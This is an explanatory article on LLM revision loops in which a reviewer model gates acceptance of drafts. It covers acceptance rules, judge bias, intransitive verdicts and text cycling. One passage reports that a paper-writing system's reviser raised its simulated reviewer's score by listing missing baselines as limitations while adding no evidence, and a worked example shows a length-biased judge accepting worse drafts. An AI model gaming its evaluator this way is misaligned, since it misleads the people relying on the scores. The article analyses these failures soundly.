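# Reviewer models as acceptance gates for iterative LLM drafts

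## What is a reviewer-gated revision loop?

A reviewer-gated revision loop is a procedure for improving a text with a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. One call to the model rewrites the text, another judges the rewrite, and a fixed rule determines from that judgement whether the new version replaces the old one. The procedure then repeats with the version that was kept. A text can go through many revisions this way without a person reading each one, but every decision depends on a judgement that may be wrong.

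Several kinds of text now go through such loops. *PaperOrchestra* (Song, Song and colleagues at Google, 2026) presents a system that turns research notes and experimental logs into finished papers. The system's last stage revises the manuscript against simulated peer reviews and reverts to the previous version if the overall score falls. *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues at Meta, 2025) uses a gated loop to curate training data, producing chains of answers to more than 78,000 queries, with each answer preferred to the one before. The text can also be the standing instructions of an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself. A bad decision does more harm there because it affects every task the agent performs afterwards.

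### One round

Suppose that someone asks why bread goes stale, and a model answers:

> Bread goes stale because the water in it evaporates. To keep a loaf soft, store it in the fridge, where evaporation is slower.

This paragraph is the incumbent, the version that the loop currently holds. The reviewer, a model call that judges drafts, reads it and writes a critique: evaporation cannot be the main cause, since bread stales in a sealed bag too, and the answer ought to mention starch. The reviser, a separate call, receives the incumbent with the critique and writes a candidate:

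> Bread goes stale mainly because its starch slowly recrystallises, which firms the crumb even when no water escapes. Storing a loaf in the fridge keeps it soft.

The reviewer then reads both versions and returns a verdict. The gate, usually a line or two of code, acts on the verdict. If the verdict favors the candidate, the candidate becomes the new incumbent. Otherwise, the gate discards it and keeps the original paragraph. The same model can both revise and review under different prompts, as in the loop of Cayir and colleagues.

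The candidate is an improvement, but its advice is still wrong, because refrigeration speeds up the recrystallisation. The critique didn't mention this, and the reviser didn't change it. Another round might correct the advice, but it might also garble the chemistry in the process, and then the outcome depends on the gate's verdict. A false acceptance occurs when the gate keeps a candidate that is no better than the incumbent.

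### Self-Refine

Revision loops came before reviewer gates. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a single model write a draft, criticise it, and rewrite it using all the earlier drafts and critiques. The cycle ended after four rounds, or sooner if the critique contained a signal to stop, and the last draft was the output. The basic algorithm doesn't check whether the last draft is better than the one before it. The team saw that quality could fall between rounds. In an acronym-writing task, a draft could improve in one respect and get worse in another, so they had the model score several aspects and used the scores to select an output.

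The reported gain across seven tasks averaged about 20 percentage points, but that average combines different kinds of measurement. On dialogue, GPT-4's scores of 25.4 for the first draft and 74.6 for the refined one are shares of a single preference vote, so they add up to 100. In mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1% and GPT-3.5 did not change, because the critiques missed errors. ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics answers was essentially "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When feedback from an outside source indicated whether the current answer was wrong, the gain rose to 5 points or more.

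Later work questioned both the loop and its gains. *ATLAS* (2026) used *Self-Refine* as a baseline and found that, on most questions, the feedback call accepted the first draft, so no revision took place. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) summarises experiments in which Olausson and colleagues got only modest improvements when a model repaired its own programs, because its feedback on them was poor. The sceptical studies share a puzzle that *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls a paradox: if a model knows where its answer is wrong, why did it not give the right answer to begin with?

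The puzzle is weaker where checking is easier than writing. In one *Self-Refine* task, which asked for a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, GPT-4's score rose from 15 to 45. It is easy to spot a missing word in a finished sentence, but not a wrong step in a plausible chain of reasoning. The same difference applies to a gated loop, because its reviewer is also a model.

### Critique and verdict

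The reviewer in the bread example identified a fault and later judged whether the rewrite was an improvement. In some systems, the reviewer does both in a single reply. *Science or Slop?* (2026) describes a paper-revising loop in which the reviewing model returns a list of weaknesses and a rating from 1 to 10. Even when a model does both jobs at once, it can be good at one and poor at the other.

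Part of the reason is that a verdict between two drafts has only two possible values, so guessing is right half the time, whereas guessing doesn't produce a useful critique. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models' preferences and accompanying critiques with human ones. A correct preference came with a flawed critique 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They counted a critique as flawed if it overlapped too little with what the human critics had written, so the figures may include some sound but unusual critiques. A wrong preference almost always came with a flawed critique. *RealCritic* (2025) concludes that a benchmark that grades critiques by whether the verdict is correct will pass poor ones.

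Zhou and colleagues tested judge models at selecting answers and at guiding revisions. When choosing the best of ten answers, the strongest judge did better than the best of the conventional reward models, which output only a score. The team then used the judges' critiques to guide nine successive revisions. For every judge that could write critiques, the result was on average 0.4% to 5.9% worse than the better of two simpler procedures, picking from ten separate answers or taking the model's single default answer.

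More recent results are more favorable to critiques. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models one round of feedback and one revision. Scores from an independent judge, a model that had taken no part in the revision, rose in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. Success was easier than in the earlier test because the critic saw the criteria the judge would use, and the revision was compared with a single first draft instead of the best of ten. Results also depend on which model writes the critique. In *CompassJudger-2* (2025), critiques from the model of that name improved every system that received them, while those from a rival judge often made the answers worse.

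The two abilities are still not independent. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared faulty answers that a model could repair on its own with ones it could repair only after user feedback. The model was 15.5 percentage points less accurate at judging the second group. A gate's verdicts would therefore be least reliable on the drafts that the model most needs help to repair.

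A gate can limit the harm from a bad critique by discarding the resulting candidate, but it cannot supply a good one. Of the failed *Self-Refine* cases that Madaan and colleagues examined by hand, 94% resulted from feedback that misplaced the error or proposed the wrong fix, and only 6% from the reviser misapplying good feedback. With critiques like those, even a perfect gate would mostly return the first draft.

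### Scores, comparisons and checklists

There are three common ways to ask for a verdict, and Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, set them side by side. In pointwise scoring the reviewer sees one draft at a time and rates it on a scale. A typical prompt, printed in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), asks for a whole number from 0 to 100 with helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness in mind. The first bread paragraph might get 55 and the second 70. Pairwise comparison puts both paragraphs in front of the reviewer and asks which is better. Rubric-based judging replaces the general impression with a checklist of yes-or-no questions, for example:

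- Does the answer name the change in the starch?
- Does it give storage advice that works?
- Is it shorter than 60 words?

The first paragraph satisfies one line of this checklist and the second satisfies two. The checklist also exposes the fault that the critique missed, but only if it includes a question about storage and the reviewer can judge how refrigeration affects bread.

A pointwise score depends on what the reviewer takes a 70 to mean, and a pairwise verdict can depend on which draft comes first. Pombal and colleagues note that a yes-or-no checklist avoids both problems, but find that models using one still favour their own output. Order effects return if the rubric lists possible scores instead of yes and no. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that models prefer options at certain positions in the list.

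Pairwise comparisons and scores can also give different verdicts on the same two drafts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models judge closely matched answers both ways. The models still picked winners even though their own scores for the two answers differed on average by less than 0.4 on a ten-point scale. Yagubyan argues that a forced choice exaggerates tiny differences. But the scores clustered around 9.3 and 9.4, so the scale may have had no room left to show a real difference. Under either explanation, a gate that accepts a pairwise winner will let through drafts that a gate requiring a clear rise in score would reject.

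### Three loops

A loop also needs a rule for when to stop and which version to return. The simplest rule is to revise a fixed number of times and return the last draft, which is *Self-Refine* with its early stop removed. This requires no verdict, but it risks returning a draft that revision has made worse. Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) report in *CriticGen* that their refinement step improved 73.17% of answers and left 93.28% no worse, so about 6.7% got worse. That is a good record for one step, but if ten rounds each carried the same independent risk, about half of all drafts would get worse at least once (1 − 0.9328¹⁰ ≈ 0.50), and the loop could undo the damage only by luck in a later round.

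Another design revises a draft until the reviewer's score reaches a threshold. *RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test framework for writing agents, works this way. The agent drafts a section, gives it a score from 1 to 10 and a written critique, and marks it complete at 8 or above. Below 8, it revises the section, and the new text overwrites the old before the next review. Some models, including Claude 4.5 and Qwen3-32B, revised a great deal, often without improving the text. Because the threshold only determines when revision stops, a bad revision can replace a good draft that scored just below 8.

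A gated loop keeps a revision only if the reviewer judges it better than the current draft. Suppose a first draft scores 6, its revision scores 7, and the next revision scores 5. A loop fixed at two revisions returns the draft that scored 5. A loop with a stopping threshold of 8 continues revising from that draft. A gated loop keeps the draft that scored 7, and can either stop there or try revising it again. Cayir and colleagues stop at the first rejection and allow at most ten rounds. *Review Arcade* (2026) tests whether authors can raise the scores that models give their papers, and a rejected edit there leaves the paper unchanged for that round. These differences, and how ties are handled, determine what a gate can guarantee.

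### What a judged score contains

A gated loop acts on the judged score. What its user wants is true quality: how good the draft is by the standard that matters, such as factual correctness or the opinion of an expert. One equation connects the two:

judged score = true quality + reviewer bias + scoring noise

Scoring noise is the variation in a reviewer's scores when it judges the same text more than once. Reviewer bias is a consistent error in one direction. The equation simplifies a model from *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), which splits benchmark scores into the average result of the system under test, the effects of the question and of the particular answer, an offset for each judge, and a remainder. *CyclicJudge* measures each judge's offset from the average of a panel of judges, so an error shared by the whole panel does not show up in these offsets. Here bias means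 distance from true quality, which includes that shared error.

Reviewers can give the same answers very different scores. On a set of 80 questions, answers from the small model Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 8.02 out of 10 when judged by Qwen itself and 5.99 when judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6. With an acceptance threshold of 8, a first draft with these average scores would pass if Qwen were the reviewer but need revision if Sonnet were.

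Noise and bias in the equation need different remedies. Averaging *k* independent readings divides the variance of the noise by *k*. It does not reduce bias, because every reading contains the same error. Reducing bias takes different judges or a comparison with human verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) takes the second approach, using human-labelled examples to estimate how often a judge errs in each direction and correcting the judge's average accordingly. This makes an average over many texts more accurate, but it cannot identify which individual drafts a gate accepted by mistake. Neither remedy raises true quality, which improves only when the reviser writes a better draft.

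How much a reviewer's bias matters depends on how the loop uses its scores. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists, and it credited them with 0.46 items too many on average. With such a reviewer, a loop that stops at a threshold would stop too early. A gate that compares two drafts subtracts one judged score from the other, which cancels an error that is the same for both but not one that depends on the text. If the reviewer adds a point for length, a longer candidate gains that point over a shorter incumbent whether or not it is better, and the same preference applies again in the next round.

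## Which acceptance rules are in use, and what do they guarantee?

How much damage a reviewer's errors can do depends on the rule that acts on its verdicts. Most of the rules in use fit the same loop, in which x is the incumbent and y the candidate:

```
x = first draft
repeat up to the round limit:
    y = revision of x
    if accept(x, y): x = y
    otherwise: halt, or try again from x
return x
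```

With S(x) for the judged score of x, the common rules look like this:

| Rule | y replaces x when | After a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Strict improvement | S(y) > S(x) | halt, or retry from x |
| Improvement by a margin | S(y) ≥ S(x) + m, for a fixed m > 0 | halt, or retry from x |
| Tie-break on sub-scores | S(y) > S(x), or S(y) = S(x) and the sub-scores of y total at least as much as those of x | halt, or retry from x |
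| Pairwise preference | the reviewer sees both and prefers y | halt, or retry from x |
| Score threshold | always, as long as S(x) is below a threshold τ | no rejections |
| Best version seen | always, but the loop returns the highest-scoring draft of the run | no rejections |

Song et al. and Cayir et al. stop the loop after a rejection, which they take as a sign that revision has stopped helping. *Review Arcade* continues from the unchanged paper. This gives the reviser another chance, but only a new critique or random sampling can make the next attempt differ from the last.

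*Autoreason* (SHL0MS and Hermes Agent, 2026) holds a three-way contest in each round between the unchanged incumbent, a revision that answers a hostile critique, and a synthesis of the two. Judges with no record of earlier rounds rank the three without knowing which is which. Each version earns points for its place in every ranking (a Borda count), and the highest total wins. An open-source tool with the same design, *uditgoenka/autoresearch v1.9.0*, stops by default after three wins in a row. It also stops if the incumbent changes five times without such a streak, on the assumption that the loop is oscillating, though five real improvements would trigger the same stop.

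### Thresholds, margins and the best draft so far

A threshold rule accepts a draft if its score is high enough, without comparing it to another draft. In *Unilaw-R1*, a model for legal reasoning by Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), a second agent revises any answer that scores below a threshold τ, and other answers stay as they are. In RAVEL, Feng and colleagues define the goal as reaching the threshold in as few steps as possible, with a limit of 50 steps across outlining, drafting, reviewing and revising. *Writer-R1* (2026) uses a threshold and a round limit for open-ended writing. Stricter thresholds generally gave better results, while later rounds brought smaller and smaller gains.

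If a loop of this kind reaches its threshold τ, the reviewer's last score for the returned draft was at least τ. If it hits the round limit first, the rule guarantees nothing, and the last draft may score lower than the first.

Returning the best version removes that defect. The loop revises freely, stores every draft with its score, and picks the highest-scoring one at the end, so the result cannot score lower than the first draft. Madaan and colleagues did something similar when they used scores to select an acronym. This rule can also reach a good draft by way of a bad one. If successive drafts would score 6, 5 and 8, it returns the 8, whereas a strict gate discards the 5, so the draft that would have followed is never written. However, the rule uses rounds to revise drafts that a gate would have discarded.

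A margin rule accepts a new draft only if its score is clearly higher than the old one's. *AstroReview* (2025), a system that reviews and refines proposals for telescope time, uses a margin to decide when to stop revising rather than which draft to keep. It stops after three rounds, or earlier if the score has moved by less than one point and the new draft is nearly the same as the old one (a cosine similarity above 0.90, where 1 means identical). It requires both conditions because a score may stay the same through sampling variance alone, and a reviser sometimes responds to a critique with a near copy of the draft. How large a margin should be depends on the noise in the reviewer's scores, which significance tests can take into account.

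### PaperOrchestra's rule

The rule in PaperOrchestra, the paper-writing system of Song and colleagues, combines strict improvement with a tie-break. One round runs as follows:

1. A simulated peer reviewer gives the manuscript an overall score and several sub-scores, and lists its weaknesses.
2. The reviser rewrites the manuscript to address the weaknesses.
3. The reviewer scores the new version.
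4. If the overall score has risen, the system accepts the new version.
5. If the overall score is unchanged, the system looks at the net change in the sub-scores and accepts the new version if that change is zero or positive.
6. In every other case, the system restores the previous version and halts. It also halts when it reaches the iteration limit.

The following scores are invented. The overall score runs from 1 to 10 and each of the three sub-scores from 1 to 4.

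| Version | Overall | Originality | Soundness | Clarity | Total of sub-scores | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | |
| Round 1 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | accept, overall score rose |
| Round 2 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | accept, tie with net change 0 |
| Round 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | revert and halt, tie with net change −1 |

The system returns the version from round 2, which a strict gate would have rejected because its overall score only equals the previous score.

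The tie-break on sub-scores lets the system keep improvements too small to change the overall score, which is a whole number. A clearer methods section, for example, may not be enough to move a paper from 6 to 7. The sub-scores count only in a tie. Otherwise, the system accepts a candidate with a higher overall score and ends the run at a lower one, even if every sub-score has moved in the opposite direction.

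### What strict improvement guarantees

Suppose a loop scores each distinct text once and reuses that score if the text reappears, and the gate accepts y only if S(y) > S(x). Three things follow.

First, the incumbent's judged score never falls, because a draft replaces the incumbent only if it scores higher, and a rejection leaves the incumbent and its stored score unchanged.

Second, the loop never returns to a version it has left. Every acceptance raises the score, so a version would have to score higher on its return than when the loop left it. This is impossible because each version has only one stored score.

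Third, a scale with K levels allows at most K − 1 acceptances, because each one raises the score by at least one level. Whole-number scores from 1 to 10 allow at most nine acceptances, or four if the first draft scores 6.

This limits how often the incumbent can change, but not how many rounds the loop takes. A loop that stops at its first rejection ends within K rounds. A loop that retries after a rejection could run forever, so it needs a separate limit. If it stops after r rejections in a row, it ends within K × r rounds, which is 30 on a ten-level scale with r = 3.

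A margin tightens the limit to (K − 1)/m acceptances, rounded down. On a scale from 0 to 100, a margin of five points allows at most 20 acceptances. The margin matters more when scores are not whole numbers, because a draft could then gain a thousandth of a point in round after round. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) produces such scores by averaging all the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge model gives each. It also allows a tolerance within which two scores count as a tie, and recommends a small positive one. If a gate keeps the incumbent in every tie, the tolerance acts as a margin.

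### True quality can fall at every step

All three guarantees concern the judged score, so they can hold while true quality falls. Suppose each revision adds a confident but empty sentence that lowers true quality by one point, and a reviewer with a bias towards length adds two points for the extra text. Over three rounds, the judged score rises from 6 to 9 while true quality falls from 6 to 3. The judged score never falls, no version comes back, and the loop stays within its limit of acceptances, even though every accepted revision made the draft worse.

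Something like this happened in early tests of PaperOrchestra, when the reviser raised the simulated reviewer's score by listing missing baselines (comparisons with other methods) as limitations. The edit added no evidence to the paper, but any rule based on that score would have accepted it. Song and colleagues kept the acceptance rule and changed the reviser's prompt to forbid stating any limitations. This prevents the problem, but it also stops the reviser from adding limitations that readers should know about.

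### Ties and fresh scores

The ban on returning to an old version also depends on how the rule treats ties, which is easy to get wrong. In the invented example, the versions from rounds 1 and 2 have the same overall score and the same total of sub-scores. If the reviser had restored the round 1 text in round 3, the net change would have been zero, and PaperOrchestra's rule would have accepted it. The next revision could then restore the round 2 text, and the two versions could keep alternating until the iteration limit. The first guarantee would still hold, because the judged score stays at 6 throughout.

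Accepting a tie only if the total of the sub-scores rises repairs the rule. Each acceptance then raises either the overall score or, if that is unchanged, the total of the sub-scores. As before, an earlier version could return only if it outranked itself. The limit on acceptances is higher because each overall score can now occur with several totals. In the example, ten overall levels and ten possible totals make 100 combinations, which allow at most 99 acceptances.

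Fresh scores can cause a different failure, in which the loop returns to a version it already replaced. Suppose version A scores 7 and the gate replaces it with B, which scores 8. In the next round the loop scores the incumbent, B, again and gets 6. If the reviser then happens to produce A again, and A still scores 7, the gate accepts it because 7 is more than 6, so both replacements follow the strict rule.

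Storing only the incumbent's score does not prevent this. The judged score can no longer fall, but A can still return if it turns up again and the reviewer happens to give it a 9. To rule that out, the loop must also keep the scores of discarded versions and recognise their text. Even then, the guarantee covers only exact copies. A reworded A counts as a new text and gets a new score, so the loop can still return to old content. Storing scores also means that a score inflated by chance becomes the standard every later candidate must beat.

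### Cycles that survive a pairwise gate

A pairwise gate stores no score. It guarantees that the reviewer preferred each new incumbent to the previous one. The reviewer still might not prefer the last version to the first, because its preferences may not be transitive. It could prefer B to A and C to B without preferring C to A.

A reviewer can violate transitivity without any noise. Suppose that it picks whichever draft is better on more criteria, and that three drafts have these invented ratings:

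| Draft | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 |

A gate that accepts any revision that wins on most criteria can loop forever. For example, draft B beats A on clarity and brevity, C beats B on accuracy and clarity, and A beats C on accuracy and brevity. If the reviser turns A into B, B into C and C back into A, the gate accepts every change. Each draft's ratings add up to 6, so a gate that required a higher total would have kept A.

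The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in voting in 1785, and *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that they are very common when the options are nearly equal. Scoring each draft independently cannot produce a cycle, as *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) points out. Switching from scores to comparisons therefore gives up that guarantee, and it also changes many decisions. In *TrustJudge*, Wang and colleagues found that the same judge's scores and pairwise verdicts conflicted for 23% to 37% of pairs, depending on the model. Their count includes pairs that tied on a five-point scale but had a winner when compared directly.

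### How often do model judges contradict themselves?

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had a judge compare three models' answers to each instruction in a standard test set. The judge compared every pair in both orders, twice per order, and the team averaged the results. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in ability, and on 8.5% when they were close. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 20.9% and 22.9% whatever the gap in ability. Tossing a coin for each pair would give intransitive preferences in 25% of triples, since two of the eight possible outcomes are circular, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was not far from chance.

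Part of the cause was position bias, a preference for answers in a certain position. On more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences. But GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were sometimes intransitive even when swapping the order changed none of them. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced its position bias but led to more intransitive preferences. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports the same increase, although the reasoning made the verdicts more accurate. Using a more accurate reviewer therefore doesn't always make a pairwise gate safer.

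The rates depend heavily on what counts as a violation. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, counts only full cycles of three and reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Wang and colleagues also count contradictions that involve ties, such as rating A equal to B and B equal to C but A better than C. For GPT-4o, they found at least one violation in 11.7% of sets of four answers and 24.3% of sets of five. Some of that increase is expected because a set of five contains ten triples, compared with four in a set of four.

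Most of the violations in *TrustJudge* came from ties. Wang and colleagues reduced the violations by adding up the judge's probabilities for a win, a loss and a tie over both orders, then choosing the most likely outcome. GPT-4o's violation rates fell to 2.8% and 6.0%. A gate could use the same method if it has access to the judge model's probabilities.

Many of these comparisons are between different models' answers, whereas a gate compares a draft with its own revision. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, came closer to this by using six answers from a single model for each of 650 questions. Each judge compared all 15 pairs in both orders, and the team counted the fewest of the 30 verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the most consistent of thirteen judges, the average was 4.08 verdicts,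 compared with 1.09 when the six answers came from models of clearly different ability.

Most of those 4.08 changes come from order effects. Gemini-2.5-Pro contradicted itself after a swap on 25% of the harder pairs, or 3.75 out of every 15, and each contradiction requires at least one change. That leaves about 0.33 for contradictions between different pairs. A gate that asks in both orders and keeps the incumbent when the verdicts disagree would avoid most of the problem. Having the judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair also helped, reducing contradictions after a swap by 16.1% and the number of changes needed by 11.0%. Human annotators did no better than the best model. They needed 6.52 changes on a sample of the harder questions, but different people judged the two orders, so that figure includes disagreement between annotators.

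In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), six newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma-3-12B, compared pairs of texts within two sets, 200 school reading texts and 200 student essays. A verdict that changed when the two texts swapped order counted as a tie. The rate of full cycles was 0.0% for every judge on both sets. In at most 4.9% of triples, A beat B and B beat C, but C tied with A. Far more often, in 3.6% to 29.3% of triples, A tied with B and B with C, but A and C did not tie.

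Brocai and Becker argue that such contradictions reveal little about how good a judge is, because they occur mainly between texts of similar quality, where a wrong verdict hardly affects a ranking of 200 texts. That is a fair defence of the judges, but a gate normally compares similar texts. Chains of ties do no harm if the gate keeps the incumbent after a tie. If it accepts the new draft instead, it can move from A to B to C in steps too small for the reviewer to detect, and end with a draft that the same reviewer would reject in a direct comparison with A.

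A judge with a low rate of cycles can still rank the same items differently from one run to the next. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) measure cycles with a coefficient of consistency, 1 − T/T_max, where T is the number of circular triples and T_max is the largest number possible. They point out that a judge could get a perfect 1 by shuffling the items at random and answering every comparison according to the shuffled order, then produce a different ranking on the next run. In their tests on emergency triage and housing for homeless people, Llama had the fewest cycles within a run, but Qwen gave the most stable rankings between runs. A revision loop makes its comparisons in separate calls over many rounds, so it needs both kinds of consistency.

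A pairwise gate can regain the guarantee that no version comes back if it stores its verdicts and requires a candidate to beat the current incumbent and every earlier one. If B has replaced A, then A cannot return, because it would have to beat B and the stored verdict already favors B. However, the number of comparisons per candidate grows with each acceptance. A method that needs fewer comparisons is to compare every draft with one fixed reference, such as the first draft, and store the reviewer's probability of preferring the new text as its score. These scores cannot form a cycle, but the order they produce may depend on the reference. When Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models using each of them in turn as the reference, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout.

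## Why do revision loops without an acceptance rule cycle or drift?

Revision loops can cycle with a faulty gate or with no gate at all. Without a gate, every revision replaces the text before it, and the reviser usually sees only the current text. Experiments on such loops have found that the wording can alternate between a few versions, the text can settle, or the answer it contains can flip between right and wrong.

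Whether a loop cycles or drifts depends partly on how the model picks its words. Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely next word, so the same text always leads to the same revision. Once a text recurs, the loop therefore repeats forever. It may repeat a single text that the reviser leaves unchanged, called a fixed point, or a cycle of several texts. If the model samples its words at random, as chatbots normally do, the same text can lead to different revisions, so the loop can leave a cycle.

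*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which two models repeatedly rephrased the sentence "We begin with a prologue" under greedy decoding. Qwen2.5-7B changed "begin" to "start" in one round and back in the next. Llama-3.1-8B first drifted from the original to "The story commences with a prologue", then alternated between that and "The narrative begins with a prologue".

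### Alternating wordings

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for such cycles on a larger scale in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*. They had models paraphrase 1,000 English and 400 Chinese sentences 15 times in a row. Eight models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, paraphrased the English sentences. In each round, the model produced ten paraphrases, and the most likely one became the input for the next round.

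Their measure, the 2-periodicity degree τ, compares each text with the one from two rounds earlier:

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂), for i from 3 to the last round

Here Tᵢ is the text after round i, and d is the normalised edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into the other, scaled from 0 (identical) to 1 (entirely different). τ is 1 if every text matches the one from two rounds earlier. In English, τ was 0.60 for Llama3-70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B.

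Comparing every version with every other gives better evidence of cycling than a high τ does, because a text that has stopped changing also gets a τ of 1. In this comparison, even-numbered versions resembled one another, as did odd-numbered ones. In one example, GPT-4o-mini called the filibuster a "safeguard" in one round, a "protection" in the next, and then a "safeguard" again.

Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to paraphrasing being reversible, meaning that if B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B. They measured how predictable each text was to the model given the previous one, and how predictable the previous one was given the new text. Both measures of predictability rose over the rounds until they were about equal. By then, the most likely rewording of a text was something close to the version before it.

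Other tasks on whole paragraphs gave similar values, with a τ of 0.83 for simplifying, 0.86 for polishing, 0.87 for translating between English and Chinese, and 0.65 for switching between informal and formal style. Translation and style switching are weaker evidence because those loops alternated between two opposite instructions, which builds in a two-round cycle. Polishing is the closest of these tasks to what a reviser does.

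The cycles persisted when the team picked one of four prompts at random in each round, when four different models took turns, and when the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, rose from 0.6 to 1.5. Temperatures above 1.5 produced nonsense. Instructing the model to vary its vocabulary and sentence structure lowered τ from 0.80 to 0.67, but texts two rounds apart still differed by only 0.33, compared with 0.68 for a text and its direct paraphrase. When the model was also shown the previous version, so that it could avoid repeating either that or the current one, the cycle lasted three rounds instead of two.

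The loops were periodic partly because they always continued with the most likely of the ten paraphrases. Periodicity fell when they continued with a random one. Geng and colleagues sampled a single output per round and saw much more variety. They ran GPT-4o-mini for 500 rounds on 450 sentences from books, film scripts and news. In the last 50 rounds, between 66% and 76% of the loops, depending on the source, still produced at least one sentence that had not appeared before. But each loop mostly repeated a small set of sentences, typically about ten.

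With paragraphs, the whole text seldom came back word for word, but individual sentences often did. Stored scores block only exact copies of a whole paragraph, so they would not prevent most of this repetition.

### Texts that settle

Revision loops can also converge quickly. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from ICML, a machine-learning conference, ten times each. They applied the same edit distance to consecutive versions to measure Δₜ, the share of the text that changes in round t. At temperature 0, which makes the output close to deterministic, the average change fell from 5.9% in the first round to 0.03% in the last.

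At the default temperature, an exponential curve described the average change:

Δₜ ≈ 0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

The change per round falls toward a floor of 0.7%, and the amount above that floor shrinks by about 60% each round. The fit is close (R² = 0.990), but a curve with three free parameters can easily fit ten smoothly falling averages this well.

Wu and colleagues counted a text as approximately settled if two consecutive rounds each changed less than 2% of it and altered its word count by less than 3%.

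| | Temperature 0 | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rounds until approximately settled | 1.38 | 2.42 |
| Mean rounds until a revision changed nothing | 2.60 | 4.66 |
| Abstracts with at least one such revision | 100% | 94% |
| Abstracts unchanged in the final round | 92% | 56% |

The last two rows show that an abstract can change again after a round that leaves it unchanged. At the default temperature, 94% of the abstracts had at least one round without any change, but only 56% were unchanged in the final round, because many had started to change again by small amounts. A few did so even at temperature 0, which could not happen if the model were fully deterministic.

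Code behaves similarly. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to make 230 Java files more readable, five times in a row. The model left 45% of lines unchanged in the first round, 76% in the second and 92% in the fifth.

### Why do the results differ?

The instructions probably explain much of the difference. A model asked to paraphrase has to change the text while keeping its meaning. A model that follows this instruction has no fixed point, so its shortest possible cycle contains two texts. If it must also avoid the previous version, the shortest cycle contains three, which is what Wang and colleagues found. By contrast, the prompt for the ICML abstracts told GPT-5.5 to keep any sentence that was already optimal and to avoid unnecessary synonyms.

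The polishing result is harder to reconcile with the abstracts, since both tasks ask for a better text. But the polishing prompt was a single line that didn't give the model permission to leave anything unchanged. Peitek and colleagues found some evidence that such details matter even within one recent model. GPT-5.1 settled under a general request for readability, but a prompt that emphasised variable and method names could make it rename them back and forth.

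The choice of measure also affects which behaviour is visible:

| Behaviour | Distance from the previous version | Distance from the version two rounds back |
|---|---|---|
| Text has settled | 0 | 0 |
| Text alternates between two versions | above 0 | 0 |
| Text keeps changing without return | above 0 | above 0 |

τ uses only the right-hand column, so it cannot separate the first two rows. The measure for the abstracts uses only the middle column, so it cannot separate the last two. The small changes in consecutive abstracts rule out large alternations, but the floor of 0.7% could hide small ones. It amounts to about ten characters in an abstract of 1,500, enough for a few hyphens that go in and out. A loop that records both distances can tell all three cases apart.

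Two further differences are hard to isolate. GPT-5.5 is newer than any of the models in the paraphrasing experiments, and no one has run both prompts on both generations. The starting texts also differ, because published abstracts have already been carefully edited and leave little to revise.

A text has settled when this reviser, under this prompt, no longer changes it, but a settled text is not necessarily good. If the reviser in the bread example believes that a fridge keeps bread soft, the wrong storage advice can survive any number of rounds. The Java files also drifted a long way before they settled. They were already meant as models of good practice, yet five rounds increased their average length from 58 lines of code to over 73 and removed nearly all the inline comments. Occasionally a round also broke a program.

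Wu and colleagues checked quality by having Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the original, the first revision and the tenth for ten of the abstracts. It chose the tenth every time, with full marks for technical accuracy. This is encouraging, but only one model judged the ten abstracts, and none of the papers' authors took part.

### Flipping between right and wrong

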